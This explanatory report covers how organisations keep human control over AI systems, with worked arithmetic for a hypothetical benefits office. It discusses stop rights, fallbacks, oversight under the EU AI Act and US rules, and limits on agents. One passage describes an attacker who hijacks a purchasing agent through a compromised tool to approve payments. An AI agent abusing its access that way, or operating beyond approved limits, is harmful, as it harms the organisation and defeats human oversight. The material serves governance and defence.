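# Keeping human control of an AI system from design to decommissioning

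## What it means to control an AI system, and who holds that control

Human control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability of people to decide what the system may do, to know what it does, to stop or change it, and to put things right when its output is wrong. Public offices, banks, hospitals and employers use such systems to sort applications, draft letters and recommend decisions, and often the organisation that uses the system did not build it. Control therefore depends on both organisational authority and technical means, and a manager who needs to stop a system may have only one of them.

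A hypothetical benefits office receives 2,000 applications every working day. It has bought access to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write prose. The model summarises each application and proposes a decision, which a caseworker reviews before it takes effect. Fifteen caseworkers each spend seven hours a day on these reviews, so each caseworker handles about 133 proposals a day and has a little over three minutes for each one.

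Normally 2% of the proposals are wrong, which is 40 a day. At exactly three minutes per review, each caseworker has only 20 minutes a day left for everything else, including sorting out the two or three wrong proposals they are likely to get.

### The system and the model inside it

When staff in the office complain that "the AI" got a case wrong, they may mean the model or the whole system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the research literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that many blur this distinction. They propose a fairly clear one for today's neural networks. A model is a set of trained parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) together with the architecture needed to run them. An AI system is one or more models, an interface that takes in inputs and delivers outputs,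 and the configuration that joins the parts. The preamble to the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction, in that a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*).

For the benefits office, this line divides what staff see as a single tool. By the test that Sun and colleagues apply, the model includes the weights but not the standing instructions sent with every application, the benefit rules the software looks up, or the setting that controls how randomly words are chosen. The office can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon, but it cannot rewrite the weights.

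A fault can lie in the model or in the system built around it. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, over its obscene output. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had drawn the material out. Sun and colleagues compare this case with the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which concerned the personal data used in training. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but this change to the system may well have left the data in the model's weights.

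An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. The European Commission treats agents as AI systems under the Act because they usually have some kind of interface. If the benefits office let its software send the decision letter and update the payment record, that software would be an agent, and a wrong proposal would lead to a wrong payment without any human involvement.

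### The life of a system, and who does what

An AI system passes through design, purchase or building, testing, use, change and withdrawal. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) divides the same lifecycle into more stages. Its "discover" phase covers design, data, training and evaluation, and its "operate" phase covers integration, deployment and monitoring. Decommissioning comes last. The agency places human oversight and accountability structures in the design stage, before the system is built. The standard has no separate stage for change because the agency expects teams to revisit the requirements, data or model in response to feedback at any point in the lifecycle. A separate stage for change is useful to a buyer, since the seller may alter the model while the buyer is using it.

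"Withdrawal" here means taking a system out of service for good. The AI Act uses the word more narrowly, to mean keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. It uses "recall" for returning a system already in users' hands to its maker or taking it out of service.

The Act also defines two roles for the organisations involved, in *Article 3* of the European Commission's online edition. A *provider* is the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. An office that builds a system for its own use and puts it into service under its own name is both. The roles are harder to assign when development is outsourced. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points to the words "have an AI system developed", which leave open how much control over a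 contractor makes the customer a provider. In the case of the benefits office, the company that sells the model is the provider and the office is the deployer, but the office could also become a provider, with the legal duties that go with it, if it took a larger part in assembling the system.

The *responsible manager* is the named person in the organisation using an AI system who answers for the system and may order it limited, stopped, changed or withdrawn.

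That person controls less when the office uses a *procured model*, which is bought or licensed from another organisation and often runs on that organisation's servers. The provider trains, tests, updates and eventually retires the model. The office chooses which applications go to the model, writes the instructions, decides who reviews the proposals and whether they have any effect, and can stop sending applications at any time. It cannot inspect the training data or keep an old version running on the provider's servers unless the contract allows it.

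Sources disagree on whether an office should answer for parts of a system it cannot change. The Center for Inclusive Change, commenting on a draft of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), assigned full control and accountability for the user interface to the vendor and described the buyer as having neither. Public bodies mostly hold the buyer accountable. Under the Australian standard, an agency stays accountable whether it builds a system or contracts someone else to supply it. In the UK, *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, from the data protection regulator (ICO), gives senior management overall responsibility for ensuring that a system, including a bought one, can be explained to the people it makes decisions about. The public bodies' position is stronger, because an applicant whose benefit is wrongly refused has dealt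 with the office, not the vendor, and the office chose to use the model. But being accountable for something it cannot change puts the office in a difficult position, which it can avoid by securing the missing powers before it signs the contract.

### Four powers, and what each one needs

Control over a working system comes down to four powers.

The first is to *set limits* by deciding which cases the system may handle, what it may propose, and what it may never do alone.

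The second is to *observe*. The basic tool is the *log*, the automatic record of inputs, outputs, versions and actions. Among other things, a manager watches for *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in how they relate to the right answer, that alters the system's error rate. A new benefit rule can cause drift overnight without any change to the software.

The third is to *stop or change* the system. A *stop right* is the authority to halt an AI system and the technical means to do so. It is of little use without a *fallback*, which is a way to do the work while the system is stopped. For changes, the manager relies on *version pinning*, which fixes the exact model version a service calls until someone decides to change it, and on *rollback*, a return to an earlier version of the model, instructions or settings that is known to work.

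The fourth is to *correct*. An *override* is a person's decision to reject or replace one output. When an error is found only later, the office needs a *look-back*, which is a search for other past outputs affected by the same error. It also needs an *error record*, which states what was wrong, whom it affected, what was corrected or deleted, who did it, and when.

Each power needs authority, technical means and information, and the three often sit with different people. In the benefits office they would look something like this:

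| Power | Authority | Technical means | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set limits | The right to refuse a use that another department wants | Software that holds excluded cases back from the model | What the provider and the office tested, and on which kinds of case |
| Observe | Access to case files and to the provider's records | A log that ties each proposal to a model version | Right answers for a sample of cases, to compare with the proposals |
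| Stop or change | A stop right that needs no committee's consent | A switch that routes applications around the model | Prompt news that the error rate has risen |
| Correct | The power to reopen decided cases | A search across past proposals | Which applicants the fault touched |

Authority is the easiest of the three to grant on paper. An article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, describes a reviewer who can technically reject an output but whose employer expects several hundred cleared by the end of the day. The reject button works and the reviewer can see what is wrong, but the institution does not support using the button. The same article describes a committee that has formal authority over high-risk AI but lacks information, because it learns of each deployment only after it has happened. Technical means can also be missing. Suppose the responsible manager at the benefits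 office orders a halt, but the case software can process applications only through the model. The order is valid and well informed, but either the model keeps running or all processing stops, including the payments.

NIST's framework divides the power to stop a system in a similar way. The item reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4* calls for working mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use, and for people who understand that this is their job. Philosophers came to the subject through a debate about autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, take the phrase to mean understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility together, rather than just the right to operate a machine. They concede that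 it has no settled definition and works more as a philosophy of control than as a procedure. Still, it includes understanding, which a list of permissions leaves out, and a person who does not understand a system cannot know when to use a permission.

### Control, oversight and the loop

Laws and policies tend to treat "human oversight" and "human control" as a single requirement. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them. It uses "control" for operational steps that people take before or while the system acts, to prevent a failure. Oversight, as the paper uses the term, either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it serves to detect failures, repair them, or give people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, a software rule that keeps appeals away from the model is control, while a monthly audit of decisions already sent and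 an applicant's right to have a person reconsider a refusal are both oversight. Some oversight is meant to prevent failures, such as an alarm that calls a human when something unusual happens, but it works only if that human can then exercise control.

Manheim and Homewood use "control" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. The four powers above cover both halves of what they call supervision. The distinction matters when a manager has to say what a given safeguard can do. Finding a mistake afterwards may be good enough if it delays an applicant by a week, but if it would leave her unable to pay the rent, the safeguard has to work before the letter goes out.

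Whether a safeguard counts as oversight or control depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the system from outside if the system is only the line, but the inspection is a control within the system if it includes the inspector. The same applies to the caseworkers. On this account, management may choose either description but has to say which it has chosen and how the arrangement achieves its purpose.

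An older set of three terms, from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, classifies arrangements by the person's role. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person can intervene in every decision, as the caseworkers can. *Human-on-the-loop* means that a person takes part in the design and monitors the system as it runs, like a supervisor who watches the day's figures and steps in when they look odd. *Human-in-command* means that a person, like the responsible manager, oversees the system's whole activity, including its wider effects, and decides when and how to use the system, or whether to use it at all.

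"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe where a person is placed in relation to the system, not how much control that person has. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human in the loop can be a "veneer" over an automatic process, approving decisions the computer has already made. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against one's own knowledge or the evidence at hand, makes this more likely. People on the loop can also miss failures. Hospital infusion pumps, for example, have fixed dose ranges and staff who monitor them, but alert fatigue or a miscommunication can still let a failure through.

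As a rough measure of supervision Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying three rates:

coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage is the share of outputs that are checked, detection is the share of errors in those outputs that the check finds, and remediation is the share of found errors that are corrected. The benefits office has 100% coverage. If it also corrects every error it finds, the product of the three equals the detection rate, which cannot be determined from the staffing plan. How many of the 40 wrong proposals get through depends on what a caseworker can notice in three minutes.

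### Stated, working and evidenced controls

Auditors ask separately whether an organisation has designed a control, whether it has put the control into practice, and whether the control operated. The Mondaq article applies this distinction to AI as three layers. A *stated control* is a promise made in a policy or contract. A *working control* is the mechanism that carries out that promise in the workplace. *Evidence* is the record that the mechanism worked in a particular case or over a period.

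The benefits office's stated control is that a caseworker reviews every proposal. To learn whether it works, an auditor would check whether the caseworker's screen shows the application itself or only the model's summary, whether she can reject a proposal in one step, and whether a day with many rejections counts against her. The article lists eight things to trace in this way: what triggers the control, who performs it, with what information, with what authority, at what moment, what record it leaves, what response follows, and whether the lessons are used to improve the process. Timing deserves particular scrutiny because "human review" could mean a check before payment or one after it, when it is too late to stop the money.

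The office would record 2,000 approvals a day even if every caseworker clicked "accept" without reading, so the approvals alone do not show that anyone is checking the proposals. Overrides are better evidence. If the errors fall at random among the proposals, a caseworker has about one chance in fifteen of meeting no wrong proposal on a given day, so a day without overrides is unremarkable. Over a five-day week of about 667 proposals, the chance is less than one in half a million, so a caseworker who logs no overrides all week has almost certainly let wrong proposals through. A log full of overrides is less conclusive, because some may have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The only way to find out is to have someone decide a sample of the cases again without seeing the first result.

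## What the law requires, of whom and from when

If the benefits office is in an EU country, most of the AI Act's rules on overseeing and stopping a system like its own apply from 2 December 2027. A public office already using its system by then may have until August 2030 to comply. US federal agencies already have a binding rule, while California's governor has so far only proposed one.

### Whether the benefits system is high-risk

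These duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and Article 6 of the Act defines two kinds. The first is AI that is itself a product, or a safety component of one, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which regulate products such as medical devices and lifts. The product must also need an outside assessment before sale. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and access to essential public services.

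Point 5(a) of Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. A model that proposes a decision on every application closely fits that description.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it does only a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. If the office dropped the proposals and kept only the summaries, the provider could argue that the exemption applies, but a caseworker with three minutes per case will rely heavily on a summary. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically using their data to evaluate things such as their health or economic situation. A summary of a benefits claim may come close to that. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document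 its reasoning before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, keeps that duty.

The office's duties also depend on what the seller offered the product for. Under Article 25, collected in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an organisation becomes the provider if it takes a system that was not high-risk and puts it to a high-risk use. A seller that markets its software for benefit claims is the provider. But if the office bought a general-purpose assistant and wrote its own instructions for deciding claims, the office is probably the provider of a high-risk system, with the design duties as well as the user's duties. The original seller would normally have to help it with information and technical access, unless the seller has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The office should look for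 such a clause before it signs.

### What the provider must build and the deployer must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

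The provider must supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it may either build a measure into the system or specify one for the deployer to set up. If a language model runs on the seller's servers, the stop could be just an instruction in the manual for the benefits office to add a switch to its own case software. The Act also does not define a safe state. For the benefits office, it would have to mean at least that every half-processed application goes back to a caseworker.

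Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* page summarises them as following the instructions for use, providing competent human oversight, monitoring operation, managing input data, keeping logs and reporting risks and incidents. The article itself specifies that overseers need competence, training, authority and support.

Article 26 also contains the only explicit duty to stop using a system. If the deployer has reason to think that the system, even when used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. "Risk" has its product-law meaning of a potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable given the product's purpose. The office's usual 40 wrong proposals a day probably fall short of that, especially if caseworkers catch most of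 them, but a jump to 200 would probably qualify. The Act gives no figure, so the responsible manager has to choose one.

The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. For the benefits office, six months is about 130 working days, or 260,000 proposals, of which some 5,200 would be wrong at the normal error rate. If an applicant appeals in the seventh month, the office may already have deleted the record of what the model proposed. The Act also requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose, which for benefits decisions suggests keeping the logs for as long as the appeals process lasts.

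Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and tell the deployers. A provider that hosts the model may therefore be legally required to switch it off for the office, even if 2,000 applications are waiting.

After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, including data from deployers. Under Article 73 it must report serious incidents to the authorities no later than 15 days after learning of them. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two if the incident is a widespread infringement or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The 15-day limit applies only to reporting, and the office would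 handle at least 20,000 more applications in that time if it waited for the provider's report before acting.

Whether a run of wrong refusals counts as a serious incident depends on what went wrong. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A model that refuses more applicants of one ethnic origin would fall under the fundamental rights category, but one that misreads pay slips at random might not, even if the refusals leave applicants equally short of money.

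### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those sections include Articles 6, 14, 20 and 26. The dates for other parts of the Act did not change, including the transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Data protection law, including its rights to correction and erasure, applies throughout.

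Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public body that buys a language model may become subject to the full duties earlier without noticing. For example, if the provider replaces the model with a new version in 2028, that could well be a significant design change, and the duties would start then.

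The start date for Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and incident reports, is harder to establish, and sources disagree about it. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *European Union*, lists both articles as applying from 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in products under Section A of Annex I, a year earlier than before the amendment. This date has a basis in the text. The original Article 113, reproduced in the online copy *EU AI Act*, delayed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, which could include Articles 72 and 73. The new wording in the Official Journal delays only the three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to them.

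That settles when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply, but they impose duties only for high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a system high-risk, is among the delayed provisions. Article 111(2) is stronger evidence that these duties are delayed too, because it exempts systems that were on the market before the delayed date from the whole Act, including these two articles, unless their design later changes. A medical device maker that launches an AI product in 2027 is therefore outside both articles at launch. The rest of the amendment fits this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the rules for listed uses start, and the preamble aligns the equivalent monitoring duties for machinery with August 2028.

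Articles 72 and 73 have been in application since August 2026, but no AI systems are subject to them yet. In practice, they begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products under Section A of Annex I. The amendment is not explicit about this, and a court could read it differently. The amendment also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly, so the Commission has to write matching requirements into the machinery law instead.

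### Whether the delay was justified

The European Union delayed the requirements because, according to the preamble to its amending regulation, technical standards were late, many national authorities were not yet in place, and keeping the old date would have raised costs more than it was worth. The standards matter because a provider that follows an official one is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, each provider has to decide for itself what a proportionate stop or a safe state is, and may have to rebuild when the standard arrives. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it was also still preparing its guidelines on how to classify high-risk systems, how to meet the requirements and how to report serious incidents.

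Civil society groups warned that the postponement could substantially weaken AI governance at a pivotal time, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU's Digital Omnibus Threatens to Push AI Act Compliance Past August 2026*. Article 111(2) supports their warning because it counts from the new date. Every private system that reaches the market in the extra 16 months for listed uses, or 12 months for products, can stay outside the Act as long as its design does not change significantly. The delay also covers duties that need no technical standard, such as a benefits office's duties to name an overseer with authority, keep its logs and suspend a system that is harming people.

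There is a good case for delaying Article 14 and the provider's other design duties, but a weak one for delaying most of Article 26. Lawmakers could have set separate dates for the two, although an office that suspended its system in 2026 might have found no national authority ready to take its report. They did at least fix the dates, whereas the Commission had first proposed tying them to the readiness of the standards.

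### The American federal rule

In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds only those agencies. It concerns *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition includes access to critical government services, so it would very likely cover a federal office that used a model as the benefits office does. Many American benefits offices would fall outside the memorandum because states run programmes such as Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

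Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for each high-impact use. They must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train the operators, and give affected people a way to appeal. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm. If a use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must discontinue it.

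Under the EU rule, a deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to think the system poses a risk, while a US federal agency must stop using one if the required controls are missing, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The American rule is much easier for a manager to apply, because she can check whether an impact assessment exists without knowing the system's error rate.

The weak point is that an agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular use after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. An agency that has let its manual process deteriorate could cite the second ground, and poorer preparation would strengthen its case. The officer has to track waivers and report them to OMB, so any count of uses that complied, ran on waivers or stopped after April 2026 relies on the agencies' own reports.

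### NIST's voluntary item and California's shutdown plan

MANAGE 2.4, the item on deactivation in NIST's risk framework, calls for mechanisms that are "in place and applied", which requires more than a written procedure. NIST's companion playbook suggests that organisations review the thresholds that trigger a shutdown, plan backup systems, work out how a shutdown would affect connected processes, and set criteria for returning a repaired component to service. Both documents are voluntary and bind a seller or an agency only if a contract or another rule adopts them.

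California has concentrated on the developers of the most advanced models. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory "kill switch" was feasible. The order did not impose one, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required one. The state's existing law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes catastrophic risk under the law as 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or over $1 billion in theft or damage, a threshold far above harms such as wrongly refused benefits.

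The agencies' November recommendations are not binding, and the state has no power today to order an emergency shutdown of an AI model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the recommendations would give the state that power and have companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. The state would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control to order a shutdown. The order would take effect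 immediately, and a court would review it afterwards.

None of this would help the benefits office stop its own system. If the legislature adopted the plan, the office could lose its model because of an order to a developer in another country, over a danger unrelated to benefits.

### Which rules require a stop that works

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a public body, before first using a system, to assess its effect on fundamental rights, describe how people will oversee it and what the body will do if the risks materialise, and notify the authority of the results. The article requires a description of these measures but not a working means of stopping the system, so a body can write a convincing account of a stop procedure it has never tested.

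| Rule | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A working means of interruption, which the provider may leave the deployer to set up | The provider before sale, for most listed uses; the authorities afterwards |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Actual suspension once there is reason to see a risk | The national authority |
| AI Act, Article 27 | A written description | The deployer, which notifies the authority |
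| M-25-21 | A fail-safe where practicable, and an end to uses without the minimum practices | The agency itself, which answers to OMB |
| NIST MANAGE 2.4 | A mechanism in place and applied | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule provides for it |
| California's recommendations | A demonstrated ability to shut a model down | Independent verifiers and the state, if the legislature agrees |

Only California's proposal would require someone to show that the stop works, and it concerns the developer's stop. The benefits office would need a working switch to comply with Article 26, but the article does not require the office to test the switch in advance. No outside body has to test the provider's side either. The preamble to the European Union's amending regulation notes that, among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently go to independent assessment bodies. The provider of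 a benefits system therefore assesses its own system.

Supervision after sale may also be split. Where one company or corporate group developed both the model and the system, the amendment generally makes the Commission's AI Office the provider's only supervisor, which also receives serious incident reports. The office that uses the system stays under its national authority. A complaint about a stop that failed could therefore go to two regulators, one examining the design and the other the caseworkers.

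A company that breaches its duties as a provider or deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ceiling is lower for smaller firms. Each member state decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

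## Setting limits, approval points and a fallback before the system is used

The AI Act requires a public body to describe its oversight arrangements before it first uses a high-risk system, but the body itself decides what the system may do. The benefits office has to know what the model is for before it can list the model's actions, and it needs that list to choose which actions require a person's approval.

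### The purpose and the permitted actions

A stated purpose limits a system only if it rules something out. "Helping caseworkers with applications" could cover almost anything, including scoring applicants for fraud. "Summarising new applications and proposing a decision to a caseworker" excludes fraud checks, appeals and reviews of people who already receive benefits. With the narrower purpose, the office has to turn down other uses that might have worked well, or assess each one separately.

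The main official guidance on limiting agents is NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), written by six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether they could reduce the repetitive work instead. Deciding whether someone gets the money for her rent is neither, so the advice is a strong reason not to turn the office's model into an agent that sends decision letters and changes payment records.

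The agencies also recommend *least privilege*, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems and checks the permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to approve payments. The logs look normal because the payments go through under a trusted identity.

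The benefits model needs to read the current application and the benefit rules. It does not need other applicants' files or the ability to change any record. The office should enforce these limits through software permissions, because a model may fail to follow a written instruction to leave a file alone. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) prefers fixed technical limits for the same reason in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). A case study in the framework describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer. The company says the hardware blocks anything outside those terms.

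Tight access also has a drawback. A model that cannot see earlier claims will not detect that an applicant already receives the same benefit, so the caseworker has to check for that within her three minutes.

### Classifying actions by impact and reversibility

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying each action by its potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. IMDA also treats reversibility as a risk factor, and contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can easily reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation.

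IMDA reports that Dayos, a Singapore company that automates business software, applied a similar test to its own IT helpdesk. It scored every type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos says an agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

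Dayos puts access requests in the first group, as fully reversible. An administrator can certainly withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but nobody can make a person unread a file. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it asked only whether its software could reverse a decision. It can overturn a wrong refusal in a minute, and the applicant may already have lost her flat. For the office, a reasonable classification would look like this:

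| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Can the office undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an application | The caseworker misses a fact | Yes, until the decision | The model may do it alone |
| Propose a decision | The caseworker accepts it | Yes, until the decision | The model may do it alone |
| Ask an applicant for a document | Delay and needless worry | Mostly, with a second letter | Approval at first, sample checks later |
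| Pay an award | Too much or too little money | Partly, if the applicant has not spent it | Prior approval |
| Refuse or stop a benefit | Debt, missed rent | The decision, but often not its effects | Prior approval by someone who has read the application |
| Delete a record | No evidence for an appeal | No | Unavailable to the model |

The classification takes staff time to draw up and goes out of date whenever the software gains a new function.

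### Which actions wait for a person

Singapore's original January 2026 version describes four levels of human involvement, from strictest to loosest. In the first, a person approves every step. In the second, the agent pauses for approval at significant steps, such as any payment. In the third, it pauses only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount. In the fourth, a person may only audit the agent's work afterwards. IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, because continuously overseeing everything becomes impractical at scale. Its May revision also lists unusual behaviour as a trigger for approval, such as an agent picking a delivery route twice as long as the median.

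The six agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, and they would put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They would keep agents out of high-risk work, whereas Singapore accepts an agent in such work if a person controls the critical step.

The difference matters to the benefits office because reviewing every proposal takes 6,000 of its caseworkers' 6,300 minutes a day. Suppose that 600 of the proposals are refusals and the office requires approval only for those. Caseworkers could then spend ten and a half minutes on each refusal, enough to read the application properly. But 1,400 awards a day would go out unread, and at the normal error rate 28 of them would be wrong, including some that pay too little. The software would also have become an agent, doing work that the six agencies advise against giving to agents.

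Singapore's approach uses a caseworker's attention better, and the office could adopt it if it had good evidence that wrong awards were rare and easy to repair. Without that evidence it should keep reviewing everything, even though three minutes may be too short to catch much.

People have to set the rule, whichever one the office adopts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. If the model chose which cases to refer, it would treat a pay slip it had misread as an easy case and not refer it.

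### Stopping to ask, and extending autonomy gradually

The agencies recommend that the agent stop by default in uncertain cases and pass the matter to a human reviewer. IMDA adds that if an action needs approval and no approver can be reached, the system should refuse it.

Uncertainty is hard to recognise. The agencies note that developers do not typically train language models to identify questions beyond their knowledge, so a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one. The benefits office should therefore choose conditions that ordinary software can check, such as a missing document, conflicting income figures or a self-employed applicant.

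Each referral costs time, since a caseworker needs 12 minutes to decide an application by hand and three to review a proposal. If *h* applications a day go to manual handling, the work takes

12*h* + 3(2,000 − *h*) = 6,000 + 9*h* minutes

With 6,300 minutes available, *h* can be at most 33. If the model referred 5% of applications, or 100 a day, the office would be 600 minutes short and fall another 50 manual cases behind each day. A manager under that pressure will be tempted to loosen the referral conditions, so it is better to calculate the shortage before the system is used than to discover it from the backlog.

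The agencies also advise organisations to introduce agents in phases, extending their access and independence as evaluation results allow and withdrawing them after failures. The benefits office could begin with one type of benefit, or with summaries alone. However, it would need nearly as many caseworkers as before during a gradual start. If the model handled half the applications and the other half stayed manual, the day's work would take 15,000 minutes and require 36 caseworkers. An office that had already cut its staff to 15 because it expected the model to work could not introduce it gradually.

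### What replaces the model during a stop

The same calculation applies to the fallback. If each application takes 12 minutes by hand, 15 caseworkers can complete 525 a day. The other 1,475 are added to a backlog each day, so a five-day stop leaves 7,375 people waiting.

The backlog also remains after the model returns. The office then has at most 300 spare minutes a day, enough for 100 additional reviews if caseworkers do nothing else with that time. At that rate, it needs 15 working days to recover from a one-day stop and about 15 weeks to recover from a five-day one. This gives managers a strong reason not to stop a faulty system, so the fallback has to make stopping practical. The office can do this in three ways and will probably need to combine them.

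A *priority order* costs the least. It puts people with no other income or an imminent eviction first, but it works only if they make up less than 26% of applications, the share that the office can process by hand. The order should depend on facts that applicants enter on the form. If caseworkers had to spend one minute reading each application to sort it, they would lose almost a third of the day and have time for only 358 decisions. A priority order also doesn't increase the number of applications the office can decide. If 400 urgent applications arrive daily, the office can decide only 125 of the other 1,600, and most of those applicants will wait until the model is running again.

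*Reserve staff* shorten the queue but are expensive. The office would need 58 caseworkers to handle every application by hand, 43 more than it has. It could borrow some from other departments if they already have training and access to the case software.

A *partial stop* turns the model off only for the cases that the fault affects. It is a form of what the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call graceful degradation, in which a system keeps some of its functions when others fail. Suppose that the model misreads the accounts of self-employed applicants, who send in 200 applications a day. If caseworkers review the other 1,800 proposals first, they have time to process 75 of the 200 by hand, and the backlog grows by 125 a day instead of the 1,475 under a full stop. Four more caseworkers would prevent this backlog. The office has to build a way to separate the affected cases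 in advance, and a partial stop is safe only when the office knows how far the fault extends. Until then it has to stop the model for all cases, and the manager needs to be able to do so at once.

These figures assume that a caseworker can still decide an application manually in 12 minutes. IMDA warns that losing "tradecraft", the skill of doing the work without the agent, can affect business continuity. If lack of practice raised the manual time to 15 minutes, output during a stop would fall from 525 applications to 420. Two manual cases per caseworker a day, 30 in all, would keep caseworkers in practice and just fit within the limit of 33, but would leave the office almost no spare capacity for referrals.

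### The results that would end the project

Before a pilot starts, the office should also write down which results would make it abandon the system. Amsterdam had to make this decision for Smart Check, a statistical model that used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to flag applications for investigation. Investigators could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

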